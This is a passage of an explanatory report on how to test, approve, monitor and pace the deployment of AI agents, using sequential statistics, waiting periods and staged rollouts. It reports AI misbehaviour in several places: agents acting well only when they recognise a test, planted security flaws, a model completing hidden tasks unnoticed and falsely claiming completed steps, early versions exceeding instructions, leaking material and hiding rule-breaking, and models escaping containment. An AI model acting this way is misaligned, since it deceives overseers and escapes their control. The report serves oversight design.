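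In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to existing results for 206 models that process images and text. In one experiment, they imagined a company that would replace its model only if a new one scored at least 2 points higher. Testing stopped once such an improvement was established or looked unlikely, which took 63% of the available questions on average.

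In another, they compared 1,000 pairs of leading models. The sequential test distinguished the models in 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Part of this gain came from using more questions, since the sequential test could continue through the whole benchmark of about 14,400. It usually did so when the models were less than 1.2 points apart, but it usually saved at least 60% of the work when they were more than 2 points apart.

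Companies also use planned looks when testing software changes on live users, as *Let Them Peek* (2026) describes. But the method's guarantee doesn't cover extra looks, such as one taken because an executive wants an early answer.

### Tests that are valid whenever you stop

A newer family of tests allows any number of looks at the data, at any time and for any reason. These tests measure evidence with e-values, which are easiest to understand as winnings from a bet.

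A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that an agent fails in at least 5% of runs. Each clean run multiplies the gambler's money by 1.042 and each failure by 0.2, as in Wald's test. If the agent fails in exactly 5% of runs, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. If the agent fails more often, the gambler loses money on average. An e-value is a quantity that, like the gambler's money, can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true.

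No choice of when to stop can turn a fair bet into a profitable one, provided the gambler can't go into debt. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the formal version, called the optional stopping theorem. If the claim is true, a gambler who starts with $1 can therefore reach $100 at most 1% of the time, because otherwise always stopping at $100 would leave them with more than $1 on average. The general result, Ville's inequality, is that the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α.

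An overseer can therefore approve the agent when the money reaches $100, and an agent that fails in 5% or more of runs has at most a 1% chance of being approved. Reaching $100 takes 112 clean runs, one more than Wald's test needs. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the betting test is the same as Wald's test without its lower limit. If the overseer fixes a maximum number of runs in advance, a threshold below $100 can be enough, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains.

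E-values suit a process with several approval stages, because a later stage can continue the earlier stage's bet. Suppose the first stage ends after 56 clean runs with just over $10. If the second stage has another 56 clean runs, the total passes $100. The second reviewer can decide whether to ask for more runs after seeing the first results, and the 1% limit still holds. But the second stage must use new runs, because counting the first stage's results again would be the same mistake as counting a copied approval as new evidence.

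The guarantee limits only false approvals. A test with no lower limit never ends in refusal, so the overseer needs a separate rule for when to give up. The guarantee also covers only one test of one system, so a developer who starts again with each new version gets another 1% chance of a false approval.

The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a range for an unknown rate that is updated as results arrive. With 95% probability, the range contains the true rate at every moment, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tried to narrow the range faster by using older models' results to choose the most informative questions. On some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate methods.

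Flexible stopping doesn't necessarily require more data. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compares a flexible stopping method with a Pocock design for ranking 20 simulated models. With about the same amount of data, the flexible method reached its goal in 99% of runs, compared with 56% for the Pocock design. Part of the advantage comes from accounting for the limited number of questions in a benchmark.

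#### Monitoring an agent during a task

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequential test to stop AI agents that are likely to fail. A second AI model scores the agent's work after each step. The method uses earlier runs with known outcomes to estimate how scores usually develop in successful and unsuccessful runs. It raises an alarm when the current scores are sufficiently more typical of an unsuccessful run than of a successful one. A few hundred earlier runs were enough to set the threshold for an alarm.

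In one question-answering test, the researchers allowed the method to stop up to 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of them and caught 78% of the unsuccessful ones. Applying the same 40% limit directly to the verifier's scores caught 84% of unsuccessful runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the computation.

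A 40% limit on false alarms is far too loose for most businesses. More importantly, the guarantee limits how many good runs are stopped but not how many bad ones continue. An overseer of production deletions would want the second limit, which Sadhuka and colleagues say the same technique can provide.

#### Searching for weak spots

A system can perform well on average but badly on a particular group of cases. Zhou and colleagues designed a test for auditors who search for such groups and choose each new case based on what they have found so far. The auditor bets that the system performs below a required level on some group that makes up at least 5% of all cases.

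One test used an AI system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate experiment with simulated faults, an auditor who already knew where the fault was could prove it existed with 15 to 25 cases.

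Passing an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. Auditors who used a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with real faults, because they didn't look in the right places. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a test of this kind cannot reliably pass a system until the auditor has used up a preset search budget. An approval process can therefore refuse a system as soon as an auditor proves a fault, but it should count a failure to find faults as evidence only after the full search.

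### Early stopping exaggerates results

These methods limit how often an overseer makes the wrong decision, but results that lead to an early stop still tend to look better than the truth. An agent that passes Wald's test after 111 clean runs has an observed failure rate of zero, but an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 111 clean runs about a third of the time. The ordinary 95% upper limit on the failure rate after those runs is 2.7%, which is a better figure to plan with than zero.

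Medicine has the most evidence about this problem. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a review by Montori and colleagues of 143 clinical trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. In half of them, the reported reduction in risk was 47% or more, and the reported effects were larger in trials with fewer recorded events, such as deaths. This doesn't prove that stopping early exaggerates the benefit, since trials also stop early when a treatment really works well.

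A fairer comparison is with completed trials of the same treatments. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) set out the plan for such a study, and Bassler and colleagues reported the results in 2010. They compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 that didn't. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If completed trials showed that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped ones would typically suggest a cut of about 43%.

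The comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat, because trials that could have stopped early but didn't are also a selected group and tend to understate the benefit slightly. Unplanned looks at the data are a greater danger. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that researchers who check after very few events, without statistical rules, are likely to see results that are extreme by chance.

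Bayesian statisticians reply that early stopping needs no correction if the analysis starts from a sound prior, meaning a reasonable estimate of what was likely before the data came in. The updated estimate depends only on the prior and the data, whatever the reason for stopping. A sceptical prior pulls an extreme early result towards more plausible values.

Any estimate of how many approved agents are bad depends on the prior, the share of agents assumed to be good before testing. Suppose 1,000 agents take Wald's test, of which 900 are bad and fail in 5% of runs, and 100 are good and fail in 1%. About 9 of the bad agents and 97 of the good ones will pass, so 8.5% of the approved agents are bad. An overseer who assumed at the start that half the agents were good would put that share at about 1%. Liu and Garrison (2022) likewise had to assume how common effective drugs are when they simulated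 a million clinical trials in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*. Nobody has a long record of new AI systems from which to estimate how many are good.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies the Bayesian approach to model evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, using a tool that stops testing when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough. In nine experiments, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts. The resulting scores differed from those based on all the attempts by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

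Rare successes matter especially when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can look incapable at first. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies its uncertainty by five and tests for longer. The nine experiments didn't trigger this safeguard because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch tested it separately. In another simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Overseers should therefore check a Bayesian tool's stated confidence against known answers before relying on it.

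### A controller that adjusts its caution

The tests so far lead to a single decision, but an overseer of an agent that acts many times a day can instead keep adjusting how cautious the process is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a controller that becomes stricter after a failure and less strict after safe actions.

The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker AI models, acting as reviewers, also score each action. The controller adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default, and calls the total the penalty. It then picks the action with the highest value of

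usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ is the level of caution. A difference in either direction counts, so an action that the reviewers prefer to the default gets a penalty too. After each action, the controller observes the loss, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe result in the simplest case, and updates λ:

λ(new) = λ(old) + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the failure rate the overseer will tolerate, and η sets how quickly the controller reacts. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions offset one failure.

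Overman and Bayati prove that over the first *T* actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ0)/η + 1)/*T*

where λ0 is the starting level of caution and λ* is the level at which the controller always chooses the default. The result holds even if an adversary picks the situations. Suppose λ* is 3. If the controller starts with no caution at all, the formula allows 11 failures on top of the tolerated 5%, so the failure rate over the first 100 actions could be as high as 16%. If it starts at 3, the formula allows only one extra failure. An overseer should therefore start with high caution and let the controller relax.

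The researchers tested the controller on 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the solutions without knowing what to look for. The default was the lowest-effort solution, which never had a planted flaw.

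| Rule | Solutions chosen with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Controller, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Controller, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Controller, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| No controller | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller came close to its targets, but the benefit was small. At the 5% target, it solved seven more problems than the default but let through 15 planted flaws. Most companies would choose the default. The trade-off was better in a text-based adventure game with moral choices, where, with a 10% target, ethical violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

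The controller allows failures up to its target. During a long safe period λ keeps falling, until the agent is almost unrestricted and something goes wrong. This is reasonable for edits that someone can undo, but a production deletion would already have cost $2 million by the time the controller tightened its restrictions. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The controller also relies on each failure being detected, and a planted security flaw might stay hidden for months.

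### What test runs cannot establish

Every method here assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Passing 111 runs on small, tidy databases is little evidence of how an agent will treat a large one that other software depends on. The best protection is to draw test cases at random from the requests the agent will receive. Repeating one task 111 times is much weaker evidence than trying 111 different tasks, because an agent that handles a task well once will probably do so again. The result applies only to the version the overseer tested, so a new model or new instructions require new runs.

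Ruling out very rare failures takes an impractical number of runs. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in N, an overseer needs about 3N clean runs. At the costs assumed earlier for production deletions, approval makes sense only if fewer than about one in 4,000 requests is bad. Showing this by testing alone would take about 12,000 clean runs, or $60,000 to $180,000 at Bhardwaj's prices. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean runs and cost at least $15 million. A tested backup is a much cheaper way to reduce the risk.

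An agent that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of real tasks but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is 0.5%, and it will pass Wald's test more than 97% of the time. More test runs only make the overseer more confident in the wrong answer. Random checks on completed real work are harder to evade, since the agent has already acted by the time anyone decides which cases to check.

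## How long to wait, and what waiting costs

A waiting period can improve a decision because the people deciding may think more clearly after a pause, new evidence may arrive, or someone the decision affects may hear about it and object. If none of these is likely, waiting only delays the decision.

### Whether time alone improves judgment

Most of the evidence that a pause changes decisions comes from situations very unlike an approval. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so people lose money by turning down a low offer, often out of anger. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, found that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 65% to 75% when they had to wait about ten minutes.

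*Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015) reports a large online experiment with a 24-hour pause. The pause reduced refusals of unfair offers when people played for tickets in a lottery with large prizes. It made little difference when they played for cash, although a ten-minute pause had a large effect in another experiment.

Neither experiment shows that waiting makes people more accurate, because the game has no correct answer. Someone may have good reasons to give up money to punish unfairness. In both experiments, when waiting had an effect, it made people more willing to accept offers, which isn't necessarily what an approval process needs.

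In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used changes in US state laws since 1970 to estimate that making buyers wait a few days reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%. States don't adopt such laws at random, so other changes may explain part of the difference, but results from states where a 1994 federal law imposed a temporary waiting period also suggest a real effect.

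A waiting period works well against an impulse that fades. But a reviewer who approves a deletion after misreading the backup log will probably still believe the log was fine the next morning unless they read it again. Psychologists once thought a break might improve complex choices even without further work. Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported in 2006 that people chose better cars after a few minutes of distraction than after careful thought. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people, pooled the earlier studies, and found no reliable advantage for distraction.

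Experiments with AI advice are closer to a reviewer's work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make decisions about nutrition with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its answer, some saw the answer only if they asked for it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than if they saw the answer and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Since the main result combines all three designs, it doesn't show how much the wait contributed.

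Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested time more directly in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. People given more seconds per case were better at moving away from an AI's wrong suggestion, so the researchers proposed allowing more time for cases where the AI is least confident.

In the more recent fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who couldn't see the AI's estimate took longer and were less accurate. This seems to conflict with the earlier findings, but those people also lacked a useful source of information. The results are consistent if extra time helps only when reviewers have something useful to examine.

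All of these AI experiments studied timescales of seconds or minutes, on tasks with little at stake for the participants. They give some support for a short minimum time before a reviewer can click "approve", but they provide little evidence on whether an overnight pause improves a deployment review that has already taken a week. A company that wants a second opinion from the same reviewer should ask them to go back to the original evidence the next day, since waiting alone doesn't ensure that they will look at it again.

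### The value of waiting for evidence

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or wait, given that nobody can undo the development and people will know more about its costs later. They showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk should require a higher expected benefit before acting, because acting gives up the chance to use what they learn later.

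Suppose a proposal gains 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 100. Acting now is worth 4.5 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). If the overseer waits for a check that identifies every bad proposal, and then acts only if the proposal is good, the average is 9.5 minus the loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better as long as that loss is less than 5.

Real checks miss some bad cases. If this one catches only half of them, the expected value of waiting is 7 before subtracting the loss from delay (0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 100), so waiting is better than acting immediately if the delay loses less than 2.5. If the check also wrongly stops 10% of good proposals, that limit falls to 1.55.

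Waiting is worth most when the decision is close. A perfect check is worth 5 at a 5% chance of a bad outcome, and about 9 at a chance of about 9%, where acting and refusing are equally good. At 20%, the overseer should refuse unless the evidence improves. A perfect check could still identify the good proposals, but a check that catches half of the bad ones is worthless here, because the proposals that pass would still lose 2 on average. Before imposing a wait, an overseer should ask what result would change the decision.

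Evidence often arrives gradually. Suppose each day of waiting has a 20% chance of revealing a hidden fault, if there is one, and subtracts 0.5 from the payoff.

| Day of waiting | Chance the proposal is bad, if nothing has come to light so far | Average loss avoided by waiting that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 0.42 |

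The overseer should wait four days, because a fifth day would cause more loss than it avoids. Waiting four days avoids an average loss of almost 3, but the delay causes a loss of about 2. If each day of delay caused a loss of more than 1, the overseer should act immediately.

The same reasoning limits how long a company should delay deleting production data. In the earlier example, deleting obsolete records is worth about $500, and after three independent approvals the remaining expected loss is about $220. Even a perfect further check is worth no more than $220, so if keeping the records costs $20 a day, the company shouldn't wait more than 11 days for that check. If the reviewers share errors, the expected loss is about $2,600 and the company should refuse the deletion for now. A perfect check would then be worth nearly $500, so the company could justify waiting up to 25 days for it.

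These examples assume that evidence will arrive while the overseer waits. Some faults appear only in use, and a longer wait won't reveal them.

### Giving others time to object

A notice period helps only if the right people see the notice and can stop the action. Suppose the owner of some records reads messages on 60% of days and would recognise a wrong deletion. After two days, the owner has an 84% chance of having seen the notice (1 − 0.4²). If the owner hasn't objected by then, the chance that the deletion is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.16%. If the owner had only a 10% chance of seeing the notice, it would fall only to 0.9%.

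An overseer should count only the time when people are likely to respond. A 48-hour notice sent on a Friday evening may expire before anyone is back at work. Asking the owner to confirm is safer than treating silence as consent, but the request may then wait indefinitely.

The wait can also come after the action, as with Railway's undo window. This gives the owner time to object without delaying most of the benefit. It uses some storage, and it is unsuitable for deletions meant to destroy personal data immediately.

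Waiting can also add to lock-in. If a company announces a launch and then waits two weeks for objections, its staff will spend that time preparing for the launch. Keeping the approval provisional and the launch date unannounced would help.

### Anthropic's 24-hour hold

In February 2026, Anthropic waited 24 hours before letting staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered its most capable model at the time, in tools where the model could act as an agent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could previously use a new model as soon as it had passed the evaluations run during training. The company added the wait because this model showed signs of unusually strong abilities.

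Only a small group had access during the hold. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel:

- An automated audit looked for bad behaviour, including in a version of the model whose internal awareness of being tested the researchers had suppressed.
- Other tests measured how well the model could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.
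- The team gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and monitored its responses.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got access on February 24.

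Anthropic later concluded that the hold had missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only during monitored use by staff. When a researcher asked one early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Another posted internal technical material publicly against the user's wishes. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions before the final one.

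The 24-hour deadline encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic also found that its automated auditor struggled to imitate the long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred, and that limiting access to a few people reduced the variety of situations they could test.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a day of testing. Suppose something happens in one of every 100,000 interactions, and a team can test 10,000 a day. The team has about a 10% chance of seeing it on the first day and would need 30 days for a 95% chance. If the behaviour occurs only in long sessions that the tests don't reproduce, the team may not see it even after 30 days.

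The hold still had some value as a check for obvious and severe problems, and it delayed staff by only a day. But a clean result after 24 hours should have only slightly raised confidence about the model's behaviour in long sessions. Anthropic says it wasn't aware of the level of risk when it first gave staff access. It plans to repeat the hold for future models, with practice runs and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

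OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods revealed problems that earlier tests had missed.

### How queues add to the delay

The wait that a company chooses may be much shorter than the one its reviewers create by falling behind. Suppose reviewers can handle an average of 10 requests a day. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and the average time from request to decision is

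1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Requests per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of requests waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 9 requests a day to 9.9 increases the work by 10% and the delay tenfold. At 10 or more requests a day, the backlog grows without limit. Reviewers' free time keeps the delay short, though a manager may see it as a sign of too many staff. With 9.9 requests a day, raising capacity from 10 to 11 reduces the average delay from ten days to less than one.

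Making review times more uniform also shortens the average delay. If every review took the same amount of time, the average delay at 9.9 requests a day would fall to about five days. A company could get part of this benefit by sending unusually long cases to a separate team.

When stages run in series, their delays add up. If three stages can each review 10 requests a day and 9 arrive each day, a request takes an average of three days to pass through them. If each stage refuses 10% of what it receives, later stages receive fewer requests, and the average for requests that pass all three falls to about 1.9 days. Reviewing at all three stages simultaneously would also bring the average below two days, even without early refusals, but some of the reviews would be unnecessary.

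Sending proposals back for more work has the opposite effect. If reviewers can handle 10 requests a day and 9 new ones arrive daily, returning 10% of everything they see for revision raises the total to 10 a day, which is their full capacity. A stage that seemed comfortably staffed will then fall steadily behind. Stricter standards can therefore cause long delays even when the number of new requests hasn't changed.

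A fixed waiting period adds its own length to the delay, but it doesn't lengthen the queue because it doesn't use reviewers' time. If its purpose is to let others object, it can start when the request arrives and run while the request is in the queue. If a company starts it only after the last review, people wait through the queue and then through the full period.

Long queues can also make reviews worse, because reviewers with 99 requests waiting may hurry. People who wait ten days for an answer will look for ways around the process. The company should decide in advance what to do when the queue gets too long, such as accepting fewer low-value requests, so that nobody is tempted to approve the backlog in bulk.

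### When a delay is dangerous

Delaying an action that prevents harm can cost more than a check is worth. Suppose a security fix would stop an attack that has a 2% chance of happening each day and would cost $1 million. Each day without the fix then costs $20,000 on average. If the fix itself has a 5% chance of breaking something, at a cost of $100,000, a check that caught every problem would save $5,000 on average. A full day of testing would cost four times as much as it saves, but a one-hour test would cost about $830 and is well worth doing.

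A software fix may not protect users until it is released. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, corrected an error in their source code in February 2026 but didn't release a new version then. They didn't know at the time that the error created a security hole. OpenAI found in the autumn that attackers could use it to run their own code on affected systems, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

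The most urgent decision is whether to stop an AI system that seems to be malfunctioning. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody managed to stop the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

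No approval queue caused that delay, but one could easily have made it longer, so a halt should take effect first and go to reviewers afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the incident, describes a rule of this kind. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company needs to test the mechanism for stopping a run as well as the alarm, because in September the alarm worked but the mechanism didn't.

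Once a system has stopped safely, waiting is usually much less dangerous, so whoever wants to restart it can go through the ordinary approval stages.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for deployment. It said it did so because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and because early evidence suggested that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in the company's Preparedness Framework.

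Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped part of its development over safety concerns. The framework had already committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. Committing in advance can help with this kind of decision, because anyone who wants to continue must justify both breaking a rule and taking a risk.

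Smaller training runs continued during the pause, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI also suspended many other jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first. Without that priority, the pause could have delayed the work needed to end it.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends.

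The second pause followed the September escape. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety argument had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It set no end date, and work would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing.

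During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg reports that they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on October 1. In this case, waiting produced new evidence. OpenAI did not resume the run that had escaped, and TechSpot reports that the company planned to restart it from scratch with improvements to the model's alignment.

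The August pause had also included work on isolating models from the internet, but a month later a model got through a gap in the isolation. The extra time had made the systems safer in some respects but had not established that they were safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would become a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. Waiting until such an argument is ready suits the problem better than waiting a fixed number of days, but it works only if someone tests the argument's assumptions.

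It also matters who decides that the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI judged its own fixes and ended its own pause. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

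### Competitive pressure

Competition makes waiting less worthwhile. In the example with a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 100, suppose a rival will launch during the wait and reduce the company's gain to 4. Waiting for a perfect check is then worth 3.8 (0.95 × 4), less than the 4.5 from acting now. The company would do better to take the risk, although it would have waited if its rival had waited too.

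The problem is worse when other people bear most of the harm. If the company would pay only 20 of the possible loss of 100, acting now is worth 8.5 to it, and a perfect check adds only 1. The company won't wait if the delay costs more than 1, even though society as a whole would benefit from waiting at any cost up to 5. A company that sets its own waiting periods will tend to make them too short.

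OpenAI's rivals did not make a similar pause after it paused in August. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases without stopping altogether. Anthropic's claim deserves some scepticism, since TechSpot reports that the company has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

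One remedy is for companies to wait together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Agreement may be difficult because each company would have to trust the others not to use the time to get ahead. Competition law may be another obstacle. TechSpot reports that Altman has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit by supporting a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow development.

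## Widening deployment in steps

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new system to a few people first, rather than making everyone wait or releasing it to everyone at once. The company can then learn from real use while a fault can reach only those few people.

### Planning the steps

Suppose a company has a new version of an agent that manages customers' databases. The company has 500 staff and 100,000 customers, and each of them sends the agent about 10 requests a day. It could widen access like this:

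| Who has the new version | Length of step | Requests in the step | Failure rate ruled out if nothing fails | Expected failures if 1 request in 100,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 days | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 |
| 1% of customers | 3 days | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 |
| 5% of customers | 3 days | 150,000 | Above 1 in 50,000 | 1.5 |
| 20% of customers | 3 days | 600,000 | Above 1 in 200,000 | 6 |
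| All customers | Ongoing | 1 million a day | n/a | 10 a day |

A rare fault can go undetected in the early steps. If one request in 100,000 fails, there is a 55% chance that the staff and the first 1% of customers see no failure, and a 12% chance that the agent also completes the 5% step without one.

Widening deployment in steps limits harm most when a fault is common or slow to notice. Suppose the company handles one million requests a day and takes a day to notice a fault and halt. A fault in one request in 100 would spoil 10,000 requests if every customer had the new version, but only 100 if 1% did. If a fault is rare and someone notices it immediately, the company can halt after about one failure at either scale, so starting small prevents little harm.

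The company needs to track everyday figures, such as the share of requests completed, to see whether the new version is generally worse. It should also investigate every serious event, such as deleted data or an action outside the agent's permissions, because these events are too rare to affect the averages noticeably.

It also needs to settle in advance what each result will lead to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that AI companies' policies commonly set conditions for halting development and say when evaluations must happen, including after deployment. A rollout plan can be more specific:

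| Decision | What triggers it | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Enough clean requests, everyday figures no worse than the old version's, no unexplained serious event | The overseer |
| Halt | One serious event, or an alarm from the monitoring test | The monitoring system or anyone on call |
| Return to the old version | A confirmed fault, or no explanation within a few hours of a halt | The engineer on call |
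| Resume | A known cause, a fix, and a successful rerun of the cases that failed | The overseer, after a new review |

If the company writes these triggers after the first failure, the people who want to launch will be tempted to argue that the failure doesn't count.

### The rule of three

The failure rates in the rollout plan come from a shortcut that the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* uses, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains the reasoning. If each use fails with probability *r*, the chance of *n* clean uses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

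*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 uses it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without a failure.

Eypasch wanted to warn surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole surgery. None of the studies he examined had recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on a study's size, its results were still compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

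If there is one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 uses. But an overseer can't plan for 30,000 uses and then extend the step to 47,000 if a failure occurs, because that gives a bad system a second chance and raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. An overseer who wants that flexibility should use a sequential test such as Wald's.

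The rule also assumes that uses are independent. Suppose 300 customers make 100 requests each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on how a customer has set up its database. The company has 30,000 clean requests but only 300 independent observations, so the limit is 1 customer in 100.

An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. Suppose the old version has failed 100 times in 100,000 uses, a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the new one has had 1,000 uses without a failure. The new version's upper limit is 3 in 1,000, which looks worse than the old version's rate only because the company has less data on the new version.

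*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up limits makes the problem worse. If three parts of a system have each been used 30,000 times without a failure, the 95% limit on their combined failure rate is still about 1 in 10,000, because a higher combined rate would probably have caused a failure somewhere. Adding their separate limits gives 3 in 10,000.

### Random users and volunteers

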